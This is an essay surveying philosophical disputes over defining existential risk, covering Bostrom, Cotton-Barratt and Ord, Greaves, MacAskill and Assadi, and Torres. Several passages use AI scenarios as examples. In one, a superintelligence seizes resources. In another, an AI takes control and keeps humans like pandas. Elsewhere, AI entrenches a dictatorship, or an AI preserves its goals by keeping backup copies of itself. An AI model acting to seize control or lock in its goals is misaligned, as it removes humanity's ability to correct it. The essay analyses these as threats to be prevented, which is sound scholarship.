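# What counts as existential risk? The dispute over the definition

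## Bostrom's definition and the reasoning behind it

An existential risk is, roughly, a threat to the whole future of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term this sense in *Existential Risks* (2002), and researchers now use it when they discuss nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Human extinction is the clearest example, but Bostrom wanted the term to cover other permanent losses too. Philosophers have since disagreed about which losses count and how to measure them.

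Suppose a single regime takes over the world and builds a surveillance system so thorough that nobody can ever overthrow it. The regime kills nobody, and the species lasts as long as the Earth can support it. Anyone who takes "existential" to mean extinction will say this is not an existential catastrophe. Bostrom says it is, provided that the regime really is permanent and shuts humanity out of most of the good it could have achieved.

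### Risk, catastrophe and extinction

An existential risk is the chance that an existential catastrophe will happen, but Bostrom's wording makes the two easy to confuse. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that, strictly speaking, Bostrom defines only the risk, and readers have to infer the definition of the catastrophe from it.

Bostrom counts the first test of an atomic bomb, in 1945, as an existential risk. Some people at the time worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test because people have to decide on the evidence they have, and on that evidence there was some chance of disaster.

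The end of *Homo sapiens* is not necessarily an existential catastrophe. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, and Greaves does not consider such a distant ending a catastrophe. It also would not be a disaster in itself if *Homo sapiens* evolved into another species with minds as rich as a human's, which is why Bostrom writes of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and not of one biological species.

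Extinction isn't necessary for an existential catastrophe either. Greaves mentions a nuclear war whose survivors barely subsist and never rebuild, and climate change so extreme that the Earth can only ever feed far fewer people. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, adds an AI that takes control and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps some humans alive much as humans have kept giant pandas.

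### The grid and the four classes of 2002

Bostrom began by sorting risks of every size by scope and intensity, with probability as a third dimension. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which may be one person, a local group, or all of humankind and its successors. Intensity is how badly each member would suffer. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to live with it. A terminal harm either destroys them or cripples them for good, so that they lose most of their chance of the life they hope for.

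| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | theft of a car | fatal car crash |
| Local | recession in one country | genocide |
| Global | thinning of the ozone layer | existential risk |

His examples of "terminal" at the smaller scales matter for the dictatorship. For a single person they include death, but also permanent severe brain injury and a life sentence in prison. For a people they include permanent enslavement. The prisoner and the slaves are still alive. So when Bostrom counts a world regime that kills nobody, he isn't bolting an extra case onto a concept about extinction; he is using "terminal" at the global scale as he uses it everywhere else. What decides the matter is whether there is a way back. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would go in the endurable column, since humanity could eventually recover, even though it would be terminal for many of its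 victims. (A regime with a slim chance of falling raises a harder problem about what "permanent" means.)

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He doesn't define "potential", but he explains it using the idea of posthumanity, a society of beings to whom technology has given much longer lives and much greater mental and physical abilities. Three of his four classes of existential risk refer to posthumanity, and critics have accused him of building a transhumanist ideal into the concept of existential risk.

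- A bang is fairly sudden extinction, by accident or by design. Someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculating device to do so.
- A crunch leaves humans alive but unable ever to reach posthumanity. Civilisation might collapse and then fail to rebuild because earlier generations had already used up the coal and oil that were easy to get at.
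- In a shriek a posthuman world does arrive, but it is a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. One human mind, copied into a computer, might improve itself so fast that it gains control of everything and shapes the world to its own selfish tastes.
- A whimper is slower. A posthuman civilisation gets going and then gradually loses what made it worth having, for instance because minds that do nothing but compete crowd out the minds that spend anything on play.

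The dictatorship fits two categories in this scheme. If the regime permanently stops technological progress, it is a crunch, and Bostrom gives Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as the familiar example. If it rules over a posthuman world but permits only a small part of the good that world could contain, it is a shriek. In an appendix, Bostrom suggests that a single authority at the highest level, which could be democratic, may be the only thing that can prevent the whimper of runaway competition, so he does not treat world government itself as the problem.

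### What had changed by 2013

In Bostrom's 2008 grid, which the philosopher Torres (2015) reproduces in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, existential risks have a "transgenerational" scope, meaning that they affect every generation that could come to exist. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) splits this scope into two levels above "global". Trans-generational harms last many generations, and pan-generational harms reach all or almost all generations. Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. An existential risk is at least pan-generational in scope and at least crushing in severity.

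The extra levels help classify disasters that are enormous but temporary. A plague that killed most people alive would be global and crushing, but it would not be existential if the survivors' descendants rebuilt. In 2002 Bostrom had to rely on the word "terminal" to exclude such a disaster, whereas his 2013 scale of scope excludes it directly.

He also reworded the definition. An existential risk is now one that could bring intelligent life from Earth to a premature end, or could cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential" for a desirable future. Premature means before technological maturity, which replaces posthumanity as the central idea. Humanity is technologically mature when its capabilities give it a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. Bostrom expects a mature civilisation to be capable of sending out self-replicating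 space probes, redesigning human biology and running minds on computers. It doesn't have to do any of this, as long as it could do so easily and quickly if it chose to. If humanity matures, realises a good part of its potential and then dies out with the universe, he calls that an existential success.

Bostrom derives four new classes of existential risk from the new idea. Human extinction covers any premature extinction, sudden or slow. Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because it collapses for good, its progress levels off, or civilisation keeps collapsing and recovering until the species ends. Flawed realisation means that humanity reaches maturity but achieves only a small part of the value it could have had, and cannot correct this. Bostrom's example is a rich world in which machines that feel nothing have replaced people. Subsequent ruination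 means that humanity makes a good start at maturity but things later go wrong, perhaps through an encounter with hostile aliens. He includes this class mainly for completeness, since all that people alive now can do about it is leave their successors a sound beginning.

"Desirable" brings in a value judgement, as Bostrom acknowledges. He writes that extinction and stagnation are descriptive, whereas identifying a flawed realisation or a ruination requires some view of what is good. The two kinds of dictatorship therefore have to be judged differently. A regime that permanently blocks technology is a catastrophe by a factual test, because humanity never matures, whereas one that has mature technology and wastes it is a catastrophe only on some view of what the technology was for. Bostrom imagines the first kind keeping power through surveillance and chemical manipulation of the brain. But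 the factual test would also count a gentle and contented world as a catastrophe if it never reached maturity.

In 2002 Bostrom said that if it really were better not to exist, humanity's choosing to end itself should not count as an existential disaster. By 2013 he counted all premature extinction, including any that some theory of value might regard as fairly benign. He allows that an existential catastrophe could even be good overall if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain.

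### The case for a separate category

In 2002, Bostrom listed several practical reasons for treating existential risks as a separate class. Nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe by trial and error, and human institutions and fears developed in response to disasters that left survivors who could learn from them. Protection is also a global public good, which benefits everyone whoever pays for it, so markets will tend to supply too little. These reasons would hold even if future generations did not matter. If they do matter, he adds, the harm is multiplied by a further factor that depends on how much one discounts the future.

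In 2013 Bostrom relies mostly on that last point. He quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 comparison of three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

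Parfit's ranking makes sense if one counts what the survivors of the 99 per cent war and their descendants would go on to do. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, so nearly all of human history may lie ahead. If one counts only the dead, most people's ranking is right, because in a world of eight billion the 99 per cent war kills 7.92 billion people and the total war kills just 80 million more.

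This argument works only if the survivors recover. If they never do, the 99 per cent war is itself an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. He extends the same reasoning from extinction to dictatorship. If the last 1 per cent matter so much because of the future that would be lost with them, then anything else that loses as much of the future is about as bad, whether or not anyone dies. But a permanent dictatorship may not lose as much. Billions of people still live under it, generation after generation, and if their lives go fairly well, a good deal of value may survive. The argument therefore applies only to regimes that waste most of the future's value.

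Bostrom then estimates how much life the future could hold. His most cautious estimate leaves out space travel and computer minds. It assumes that the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time. That gives 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of roughly 100 years each. If a project lowered the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸), the expected gain would be 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸, or a hundred million lives. His bolder estimates allow for 10³⁴ years of biological human life across the reachable universe, and 10⁵⁴ years of experience if minds run on computers.

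The calculation treats 10¹⁶ lives, the number that could be lived, as the number to expect if humanity avoids catastrophe. If the risk instead stayed at 10 per cent in every century, humanity would last about ten more centuries on average. With a billion people alive at a time, that is about 10¹⁰ lives, and the same tiny cut in risk would be worth a hundred lives instead of a hundred million. The larger figure therefore holds only if the risk eventually falls to almost nothing. Bostrom gives reasons to expect this after technological maturity: no disaster on one planet could destroy a species settled on many, there would be fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligent advisers would be better at foreseeing danger. These reasons are decent, but the one about other planets doesn't support an estimate that assumes humanity stays on Earth.

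### How much depends on total utilitarianism

Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, counting everyone who ever lives. Neither the definition of existential risk nor the practical reasons for making it a separate category depend on this view. Parfit's ranking doesn't strictly require it either, since the lost future could also matter for its science, art or justice. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases concern for the future on loyalty to humanity as a vast shared project. Bostrom also mentions the preferences of people now alive and the duty to pass on what earlier generations left.

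The multiplication treats a life that never begins as a loss, gives the last of ten quadrillion lives the same value as the first, and does not discount for time. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that these conditions can be loosened somewhat. Well-being can include relationships, character and the appreciation of beauty; a modest discount does not undermine the argument; and it is enough if some significant part of what is good adds up across people. But the calculation still requires something close to the total view on the most important point, whether creating a good life counts in the same way as saving one.

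In the same paper, Bostrom considers someone who rejects that view and thinks we have duties mainly to people who exist or will exist. For this person, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, by an average of perhaps 40 years for each of the six billion or so people alive when he was writing, or 240 billion years of life in total. Bostrom places this loss in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction becomes very important without dominating everything else. He adds that some people now alive might survive to enjoy the vast benefits of advanced technology, so anyone who cares mainly about them must weigh speed against safety. A total utilitarian doesn't face this dilemma because the future could last billions of years, and Bostrom estimates that they should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage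 point.

Some people doubt that extinction would be very bad, for example because they care far more about reducing suffering than about adding happiness. Greaves observes that even they are likely to count a totalitarian takeover enabled by technology as an existential catastrophe.

### Maxipok

Bostrom bases a rule of thumb called maxipok on the size of the loss: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. This differs from maximin, which is the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some chance of extinction remains whatever anyone does, so people following maximin would plan as if extinction were certain and might as well just enjoy the time they had left.

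Bostrom limits maxipok to people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole, calls it "at best" a rule of thumb, and says there are other moral ends besides preventing catastrophe. In a note he concedes that ethical theories that add up value have unsolved problems with infinite values and extremely small chances. The second problem is awkward for his own calculation, which begins with a chance of 10⁻⁸. He was less guarded in 2003, when he told standard utilitarians to make reducing existential risk their priority "number one, two, three and four". A commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok* distinguishes the useful heuristic from a stronger version of maxipok, and finds some support for the stronger version in Bostrom's writing.

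*Beyond Existential Risk* quotes Bostrom's most important qualification, that the concept is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously. In the essay's example of continuous variation, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If survival without that government has a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0, refusing the government has an expected value of 0.99 and accepting it has an expected value of 0.95. Maxipok still recommends the government. A 5 per cent loss is permanent but nowhere near drastic, so it is not an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, and someone who follows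 the rule to the letter gives it no weight.

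## Lost potential or lost expected value

Under Bostrom's definition, a loss short of extinction has to be both drastic and permanent to count as existential. Permanence is hard to judge, because nobody living under a dictatorship can be certain it will last forever. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed measuring the loss in expected value instead. The expected value of the future is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability.

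### Two dictatorships

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, start from the simplest definition: an existential catastrophe is whatever ends the existence of our descendants. They like this definition because it draws a natural line and everyone understands it. They advise people to say "extinction risk" when they mean that, since "existential risk" is jargon.

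Their Example A shows why they want a broader concept as well. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming fails for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the catastrophe. But most of the damage came with the takeover, because after that something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually.

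Bostrom's definition gives the right answer here. Example B is harder: a similar regime takes over, but humanity has a slight chance of escaping. If this takeover isn't an existential catastrophe, the concept excludes an event people have the same reasons to prevent. If it is one, and humanity later escapes and recovers, the loss wasn't permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees. On their definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys "a large fraction of expected value", where value means whatever is worth wanting in the world.

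Suppose a free future is worth 100, while extinction and a lasting dictatorship are each worth 0. Suppose also that a free future was certain before the takeover, and that humanity now has a 5 per cent chance of escape. The takeover has reduced the expected value from 100 to 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0 = 5.

| Situation | Expected value | Best future still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Before the takeover | 100 | 100 |
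| After the takeover, with a 5% chance of escape | 5 | 100 |
| If the chance of escape then vanishes | 0 | 0 |
| If humanity escapes instead | 100 | 100 |

The takeover destroys 95 per cent of the expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe. If the chance of escape later vanishes, the remaining expected value is lost too, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as a second catastrophe. If humanity escapes, the expected value rises from 5 to 100. They call such a gain an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

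The verdicts change if potential means the best future still possible. The takeover then destroys no potential, because a free future remains possible, and escaping the takeover adds none. The only catastrophe comes when the last chance of a free future disappears, perhaps centuries later. This fits poorly with the reasons anyone would have for resisting the takeover.

With a 30 per cent chance of escape, the takeover reduces the expected value from 100 to 30. Whether this 70 per cent loss is "a large fraction" depends on the threshold. Greaves suggests 90 per cent but says that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. The takeover counts as a catastrophe under the 50 per cent threshold but not under the 90 per cent one.

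Greaves accepts this vagueness because the concept is vague in the same way. But a precise threshold would have its own problems. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a takeover that destroys 70 points of value is not a catastrophe, but the later loss of the last 5 points in the first example is, because the loss is measured as a fraction of what remains. A regime could also reduce the chance of escape in stages. If expected value falls from 100 to 30 and then from 30 to 5, humanity has lost 95 per cent of it, yet neither step reaches 90 per cent. The same problem arises for any threshold below 100 per cent if the loss is spread over enough steps.

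### Existential hope

Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the Earth has probably had at least one already, when life began, and perhaps others when multicellular life and intelligence arose, if these were not inevitable. They say Bostrom's definition makes failing to achieve a eucatastrophe a catastrophe, because he compares what happens with the best humanity could have reached. They find it more natural to treat catastrophes as events. If life never arises on a planet where it might have, it would be odd to call billions of uneventful years one long catastrophe.

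They also suggest a division of labour, in which some people avert particular threats while others increase existential hope by preparing the world for whatever comes. Greaves finds the second role unclear, since preparing for future dangers is a way of reducing risk. She adds that the two aims often coincide. If a project might easily succeed or fail, and success would be far better, then success is a eucatastrophe and failure is a catastrophe, so improving its chances serves both aims. The aims differ when one result is already almost certain. For example, if the world is almost certain to stay free, a takeover would be a catastrophe, but another free century would not be a eucatastrophe.

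### What "potential" could mean

Five years later, Ord (2020) went back to potential in *The precipice*, defining an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This covers extinction without naming it, since an extinct humanity has no potential left. Losing potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures, which might contain no humans, no civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes a passage in which Ord adds that "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agents that humans create.

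A post for the research group Convergence Analysis collects Ord's remarks on the harder cases. Ord counts humanity's potential as destroyed even if there is a remote chance of recovery, as long as "very little remains". So the dictatorship with a 5 per cent chance of escape presumably qualifies, and the one with a 30 per cent chance presumably doesn't. An existential catastrophe also doesn't have to look like a disaster at the time. If humanity could do far better than it does now, locking in the present state of the world would be enough, which Ord compares to parents choosing not to educate a child. Ord deliberately leaves open how the range of possible futures determines humanity's potential.

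Greaves considers three definitions of potential. The first is the value of the best future still possible. This definition fails for the reason already given. She adds that a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity even after extinction, so no good future ever becomes strictly impossible and potential never falls.

One could ignore remote possibilities, but deciding which ones are remote requires probabilities. Greaves takes this as a reason to move to her second reading, expected value. One could instead define potential as the best future that has at least a 10 per cent chance of happening. But then a fall in the chance of escape from 11 to 9 per cent would destroy humanity's potential, while a fall from 90 to 11 per cent would leave it untouched. Expected value avoids this problem because it has no threshold.

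The remaining suggestion, which Ord considers in a note, is that potential is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best course open to it. Greaves objects that many of the feared catastrophes are bad precisely because nobody expects humanity to follow that course. Under a dictatorship, for example, the best course might include the dictator stepping down. She concludes that potential, properly understood, amounts to expected value, and that using expected value in the definition is less confusing.

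### Expected when, and by whom?

People judge expected value before they know how things will turn out. A definition could instead look back at how much value an event actually destroyed. A takeover with a 5 per cent chance of escape would then be a catastrophe only if humanity never escaped. Greaves considers this a reasonable definition, and people could still talk about the risk in advance.

Judging events by their actual results has odd consequences. Suppose someone helps a stranger across the road, and the tiny delay affects which people are later born. A century later, one of them sets up a permanent dictatorship. By this standard, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Counting only the harm contained in the event itself doesn't avoid the problem, because most of the harm of a takeover, or of extinction, is spread over the centuries that follow. Greaves therefore leans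 towards judging events by expected value, though she doesn't claim the argument is conclusive.

A definition based on expected value must specify which kind of probability it uses. Personal confidence is unsuitable because someone can become more pessimistic about the future without a catastrophe having happened. Cotton-Barratt and Ord meant objective probabilities. But if the laws of physics are deterministic, the future that actually happens always had a probability of 1, so no event ever changes the future's expected value. There may be objective chances at a coarser level of description, such as the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, which President Kennedy put at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Someone would still have to choose the level. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly a person's evidence supports each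 possibility.

Evidence can lag behind events, as in her case of "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over, and people reasonably hope to overthrow it within their lifetimes. Powerful AI has made the regime impossible to remove, but only its inner circle knows this. Suppose the public's evidence supports an 80 per cent chance that the regime will fall, leading to a future worth 100, and a 20 per cent chance that it never will, leading to a future worth 0. The expected value is 80. Then leaked documents reveal that the regime cannot be removed.

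Conditioning on the leak means discarding every possibility in which the documents don't appear and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. In nearly all the remaining possibilities, the regime is permanent, so the expected value drops almost to 0 and the leak looks like an existential catastrophe. But the leak only told people about their situation and did nothing to make the regime permanent.

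Counterfactual imaging means considering what would follow if the documents appeared in each of the original possibilities. In the 80 per cent where the regime is vulnerable, it would remain so, and the documents would be misleading. The expected value therefore stays at 80, and the leak is not a catastrophe. Similarly, a falling barometer is a good reason to expect a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Greaves takes the distinction from debates about whether to choose an action for what it is evidence of or only for what it causes.

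Greaves prefers imaging because it separates bad news from bad events, although she concedes that conditioning would probably not lead anyone to waste resources. Even with imaging, the verdict depends partly on how one describes the event. On the public's evidence, a takeover lowers expected value by only 20 points out of 100 if one describes it as "a takeover", but by all 100 if one describes it as "a takeover that nobody can reverse". Past catastrophes pose another problem. Once everyone knows that a lock-in has happened, supposing that it happened changes nothing, so it seems not to be a catastrophe. For such cases, she suggests using the evidence that people had beforehand.

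Greaves's final definition restores the requirement of permanence. In the example "Short-lived astronomical suffering", a sadist creates and tortures more people this century than will probably live after 2200. The victims leave no descendants, and life is back to normal by 2200. The loss could be as great as the loss from extinction, but the later future is unharmed. Greaves suggests excluding such cases, so her definition requires the *permanent* loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value, measured against immediate and painless extinction.

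This kind of permanence differs from the one that caused the problem in Example B. Here, the future looks much worse in every later period, even though there is some chance of recovery. A dictatorship with a 5 per cent chance of escape can meet that condition. The exclusion is still awkward, because Cotton-Barratt and Ord wanted to include Example B on the grounds that people have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent other existential catastrophes, and the same is true of the sadist case. Greaves replies that the case is unrealistic and that the narrower definition keeps attention on real dangers.

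### Are futures nearly all or nothing?

If almost every possible future were either superb or nearly worthless, the choice of threshold would matter much less. Bostrom suggested something like this in an exchange with Nick Beckstead. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013), Beckstead argued that the vast size of the future is a reason to care about any lasting change in its course, and that preventing an existential catastrophe is just an extreme example. The US Constitution, for example, could easily have been a different document, and now it is hard to change.

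Bostrom replied that one can keep weakening a principle until it amounts to "do what is best", which is safe but useless. He wrote that extinction is fairly all-or-nothing, and that many sufficiently good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible course. But he accepted that global values and coordination might vary by degrees and make the long-run outcome correspondingly better or worse.

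*Beyond Existential Risk*, by Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi, names the underlying assumption Dichotomy. Possible futures cluster around very low and very high values, with little in between, and no action can move them outside the clusters. To show why maxipok needs something like this, MacAskill and Assadi split the benefit of an action in two. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. Compared with a baseline *b*, an action *x* changes expected value by

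(*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making a surviving civilisation better. For the authoritarian world government that ends the risk from bioweapons, the first term is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the second is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05. If Dichotomy were true, no available action could change *K* by much, so we could safely follow maxipok in leaving out the second term.

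One argument for Dichotomy is that decent civilisations will converge on the best one. Perhaps any society good enough to achieve 1 per cent of what is possible will eventually reach 90 per cent. Rich people might contribute to this, because they run out of selfish things to buy and spend the rest on doing good. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Some selfish desires, such as the desire to be richer than everyone else, also have no limit. And people who do spend their fortunes on morality, for example by filling the galaxy with temples, may have the wrong morality.

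Another argument is that value has a ceiling and a good future gets close to it fairly easily. Few would give up a future with a hundred billion happy and free people on a restored Earth for a 0.1 per cent chance of something better and a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction. But it is much harder to believe in a floor on badness, since adding more tortured people always seems to make things worse. If goodness has a ceiling and badness has no floor, even a tiny chance of misery spread across the roughly 10²² star systems within reach could make human survival bad in expectation. Someone who held that view might well favour extinction, so the argument is a poor defence of maxipok.

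The last argument is that the best use of matter and energy might produce a thousand times as much value as nearly any other likely use, so a civilisation would achieve almost none of the possible value unless it found that use. This argument doesn't depend on convergence or a ceiling. The evidence for it is thin and mixed, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. In one survey, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that the best experiences may be far better than the rest. On the other hand, perceived brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the physical stimulus.

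The best reply in *Against Maxipok* applies even if the best use of resources really is that good. Different groups may divide up space, and some may use their share well while others don't. If the groups that use their share well hold 30 per cent of the resources, the future achieves roughly 30 per cent of its possible value. A commenter on the paper objects that with vast numbers of groups, the differences would average out, making the total hard to influence. That holds only if the groups' values vary independently. If they all inherit the values of the few powers that first settle space, the average could still be high or low.

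MacAskill and Assadi also appeal to uncertainty. Someone who gives some weight to Dichotomy and some to a smooth spread of futures should give some weight to futures in the middle. They admit that this is too quick, because the stakes might be far higher if Dichotomy is true, and it would then dominate the calculation. They answer that there is no agreed way to compare stakes across moral theories, and that giving extra weight to theories with higher stakes would let ever more extreme theories determine the decision.

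### If smaller changes wash out

Maxipok could still hold without Dichotomy if the effects of everything except existential catastrophe eventually faded. On this view, the effects of wars, constitutions and even global dictatorships vanish over millions of years. MacAskill and Assadi point out that if the effects of dictatorships fade too, only extinction has lasting effects. The argument then supports a different rule, which is to maximise the chance that some civilisation descended from ours survives. That rule would give no priority to AI alignment, because an AI that killed everyone could carry on a civilisation that humans had started.

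They also doubt that everything else will fade. An advanced AI assigned to enforce a constitution could keep backup copies of itself and check them for changes in its goals. Groups that settle star systems might be able to defend them indefinitely, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances. A dictator whose power is secure for only ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and develop such an AI during those twenty. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, although they describe how it could happen and don't calculate a probability. The commenter who raised the smoothing objection also doubts that an AI could fix its values permanently, since new evidence might change the meaning of the concepts it uses to define them.

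### What remains of maxipok and the threshold

Maxipok may still be a useful heuristic even if Dichotomy fails. Cotton-Barratt, a forum commenter, distinguishes this heuristic from a stronger version of maxipok, and thinks that only the stronger version needs such an extreme Dichotomy. Cotton-Barratt finds a weaker claim more appealing, that most lock-ins that take humanity away from the best futures leave less than 10 per cent of the value and so are existential catastrophes anyway. In that case, following maxipok would usually be a good choice. Cotton-Barratt also complains that the essay gives people no reliable way to find the better actions it shows may exist. Another commenter adds that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in.

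Threshold definitions have a more basic problem. A certain and permanent loss of 5 per cent of the future's value is the same expected loss as a 5 per cent chance of extinction, yet on every definition above, only the chance of extinction counts as an existential risk. Lowering the threshold from 90 per cent to 50 does not change this.

One also cannot simply insert Cotton-Barratt and Ord's expected-value definition into maxipok. If humanity falls under a dictatorship and later escapes, its history contains an existential catastrophe under their definition. Someone who followed maxipok literally would then count that history as a failure, even though it ends in a free future. Maxipok needs a definition based on the final outcome, while the expected-value definition is better suited to judging events as they happen.

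MacAskill and Assadi propose that people concerned with the long-term future should work on "grand challenges", meaning events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. These include the legal rights of digital minds and the rules for dividing up space. The 0.1 per cent cut-off only determines which decisions deserve attention. People would then choose between them by comparing their effects on expected value, whether or not any effect was large enough to be an existential catastrophe.

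## Torres and others on the ideals built into the definition

All of these definitions, except those that mention only extinction, require some view of what makes a future valuable. The philosopher and historian Émile P. Torres has written about this problem since 2015. Torres at first tried to improve the wording, but since 2021 has attacked the concept as dangerous.

### Good and bad extinction

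Many researchers use "existential risk" to mean a threat to the survival of *Homo sapiens*. Torres tests this definition with a story in which natural selection, over millions of years, turns humans into a new species that is wiser, healthier and kinder than we are. Under that definition, this is a catastrophe because *Homo sapiens* no longer exists, even though the outcome looks very good. Torres calls this the problem of good extinction. Bostrom's definition avoids the problem because it refers to intelligent life from Earth, which survives in the story.

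Bostrom's 2002 definition fails on the problem of bad extinction. Suppose engineers copy a religious extremist's mind into a computer, where it thinks far faster than a brain can. It makes many copies of itself, which share its beliefs and improve themselves until they are as far above humans as humans are above guinea pigs. They kill all humans, then settle the cosmos and live happily. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and done very well, so by Bostrom's definition no existential catastrophe has happened. Yet his book *Superintelligence* is largely about how to prevent this kind of outcome.

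Bostrom could answer that the fanatics' world is a "shriek", his name for a posthuman world that achieves only a sliver of what was possible. He could also appeal to the word "desirable" in his 2013 definition. But both answers work only if the fanatics' civilisation is a poor one, so the counterexample stands if their lives are as good as the lives they ended.

To repair the definition, Torres suggested that an existential risk must threaten "either our current population or any future population that we care about". We would care about the kinder species, so its arrival would not be a catastrophe, but the fanatics' destruction of our own line would be, because we don't want it. The repair gives the right answer in both stories, but those answers depend on who "we" are, since a transhumanist might care about the fanatics' descendants. In the same essay, Torres complained that no facts can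 settle what "potential" means, since an anarcho-primitivist might say that life will fulfil its potential when humans return to hunting and gathering. The same complaint applies to "care about", though Torres offered the repair only as a starting point.

At this stage, Torres did not object to counting dictatorships as existential risks. *A New Typology of Risks* (Torres 2015) mostly refined Bostrom's grid by separating how widely a harm spreads from how long it lasts. A heritable mutation, for example, may affect one person now and many people later. Torres considered reserving "existential" for extinction but decided against it, for much the same reasons Bostrom had given.

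By 2019 Torres had compared five definitions and concluded that the best one depends on the audience. With the public, researchers should talk about human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. With scholars, defining existential risk as a significant loss of expected value may best establish the field as a serious one. But figures given to one audience also reach the other. Cremer and Kemp point out in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the media repeatedly report Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe as a 1 in 6 chance of extinction.

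### The attack on "potential"

Torres turned against the concept itself in 2021, in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, an essay for Current Affairs. Torres argued that when Bostrom and his followers write about humanity's potential, they mean a particular programme in which humanity subdues nature, maximises economic output, gives way to a superior posthuman species, and fills the universe with happy minds running on computers. On this view, a disaster that leaves the programme intact looks small, however many people it kills. Bostrom did write that even the worst wars and plagues of the past were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres thinks this view gives the rich an excuse to neglect poverty and climate change, and cites Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk. Tallinn had said that climate change would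 not be an existential risk without runaway warming.

Defenders of longtermism reply that Torres quotes selectively, and in places they are right. Torres quotes Bostrom's remark that a collapse from which humanity might recover would be "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but leaves out the next sentence, where Bostrom says we should perhaps view both such a collapse and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Torres also drops the words that limit Bostrom's "number one, two, three and four" to standard utilitarians. The defenders add that people can refuse to call climate change an existential risk and still care about it, just as calling a crime murder rather than genocide doesn't excuse it. They say "potential" stands for billions of people who would otherwise have lived and enjoyed their lives.

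In context, Bostrom sounds less callous, but the ranking remains. He also warned altruists against spending limited resources on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". That advice comes from maxipok and his enormous estimates of future lives, and the definition alone doesn't imply it. Someone can accept Bostrom's definition and still put famine first, just as a doctor can define "fatal disease" without thinking that blindness is unimportant.

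The field's own history suggests that researchers can keep the term and give up the ideals. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, divide the field up to 2020 into three overlapping waves:

- The transhumanist wave began with Bostrom's 2002 paper. Its members hoped for a posthuman future with as much well-being as possible, and defined existential risk by the loss of that future.
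- The wave that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, had no prior commitment to transhumanism. Its members still wanted to maximise value, and the expected-value definition comes from them.
- The most recent wave brought in people from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Many of them reject the aim of maximising future value. They also define their terms more loosely, and often just write "human extinction" or "civilisation collapse".

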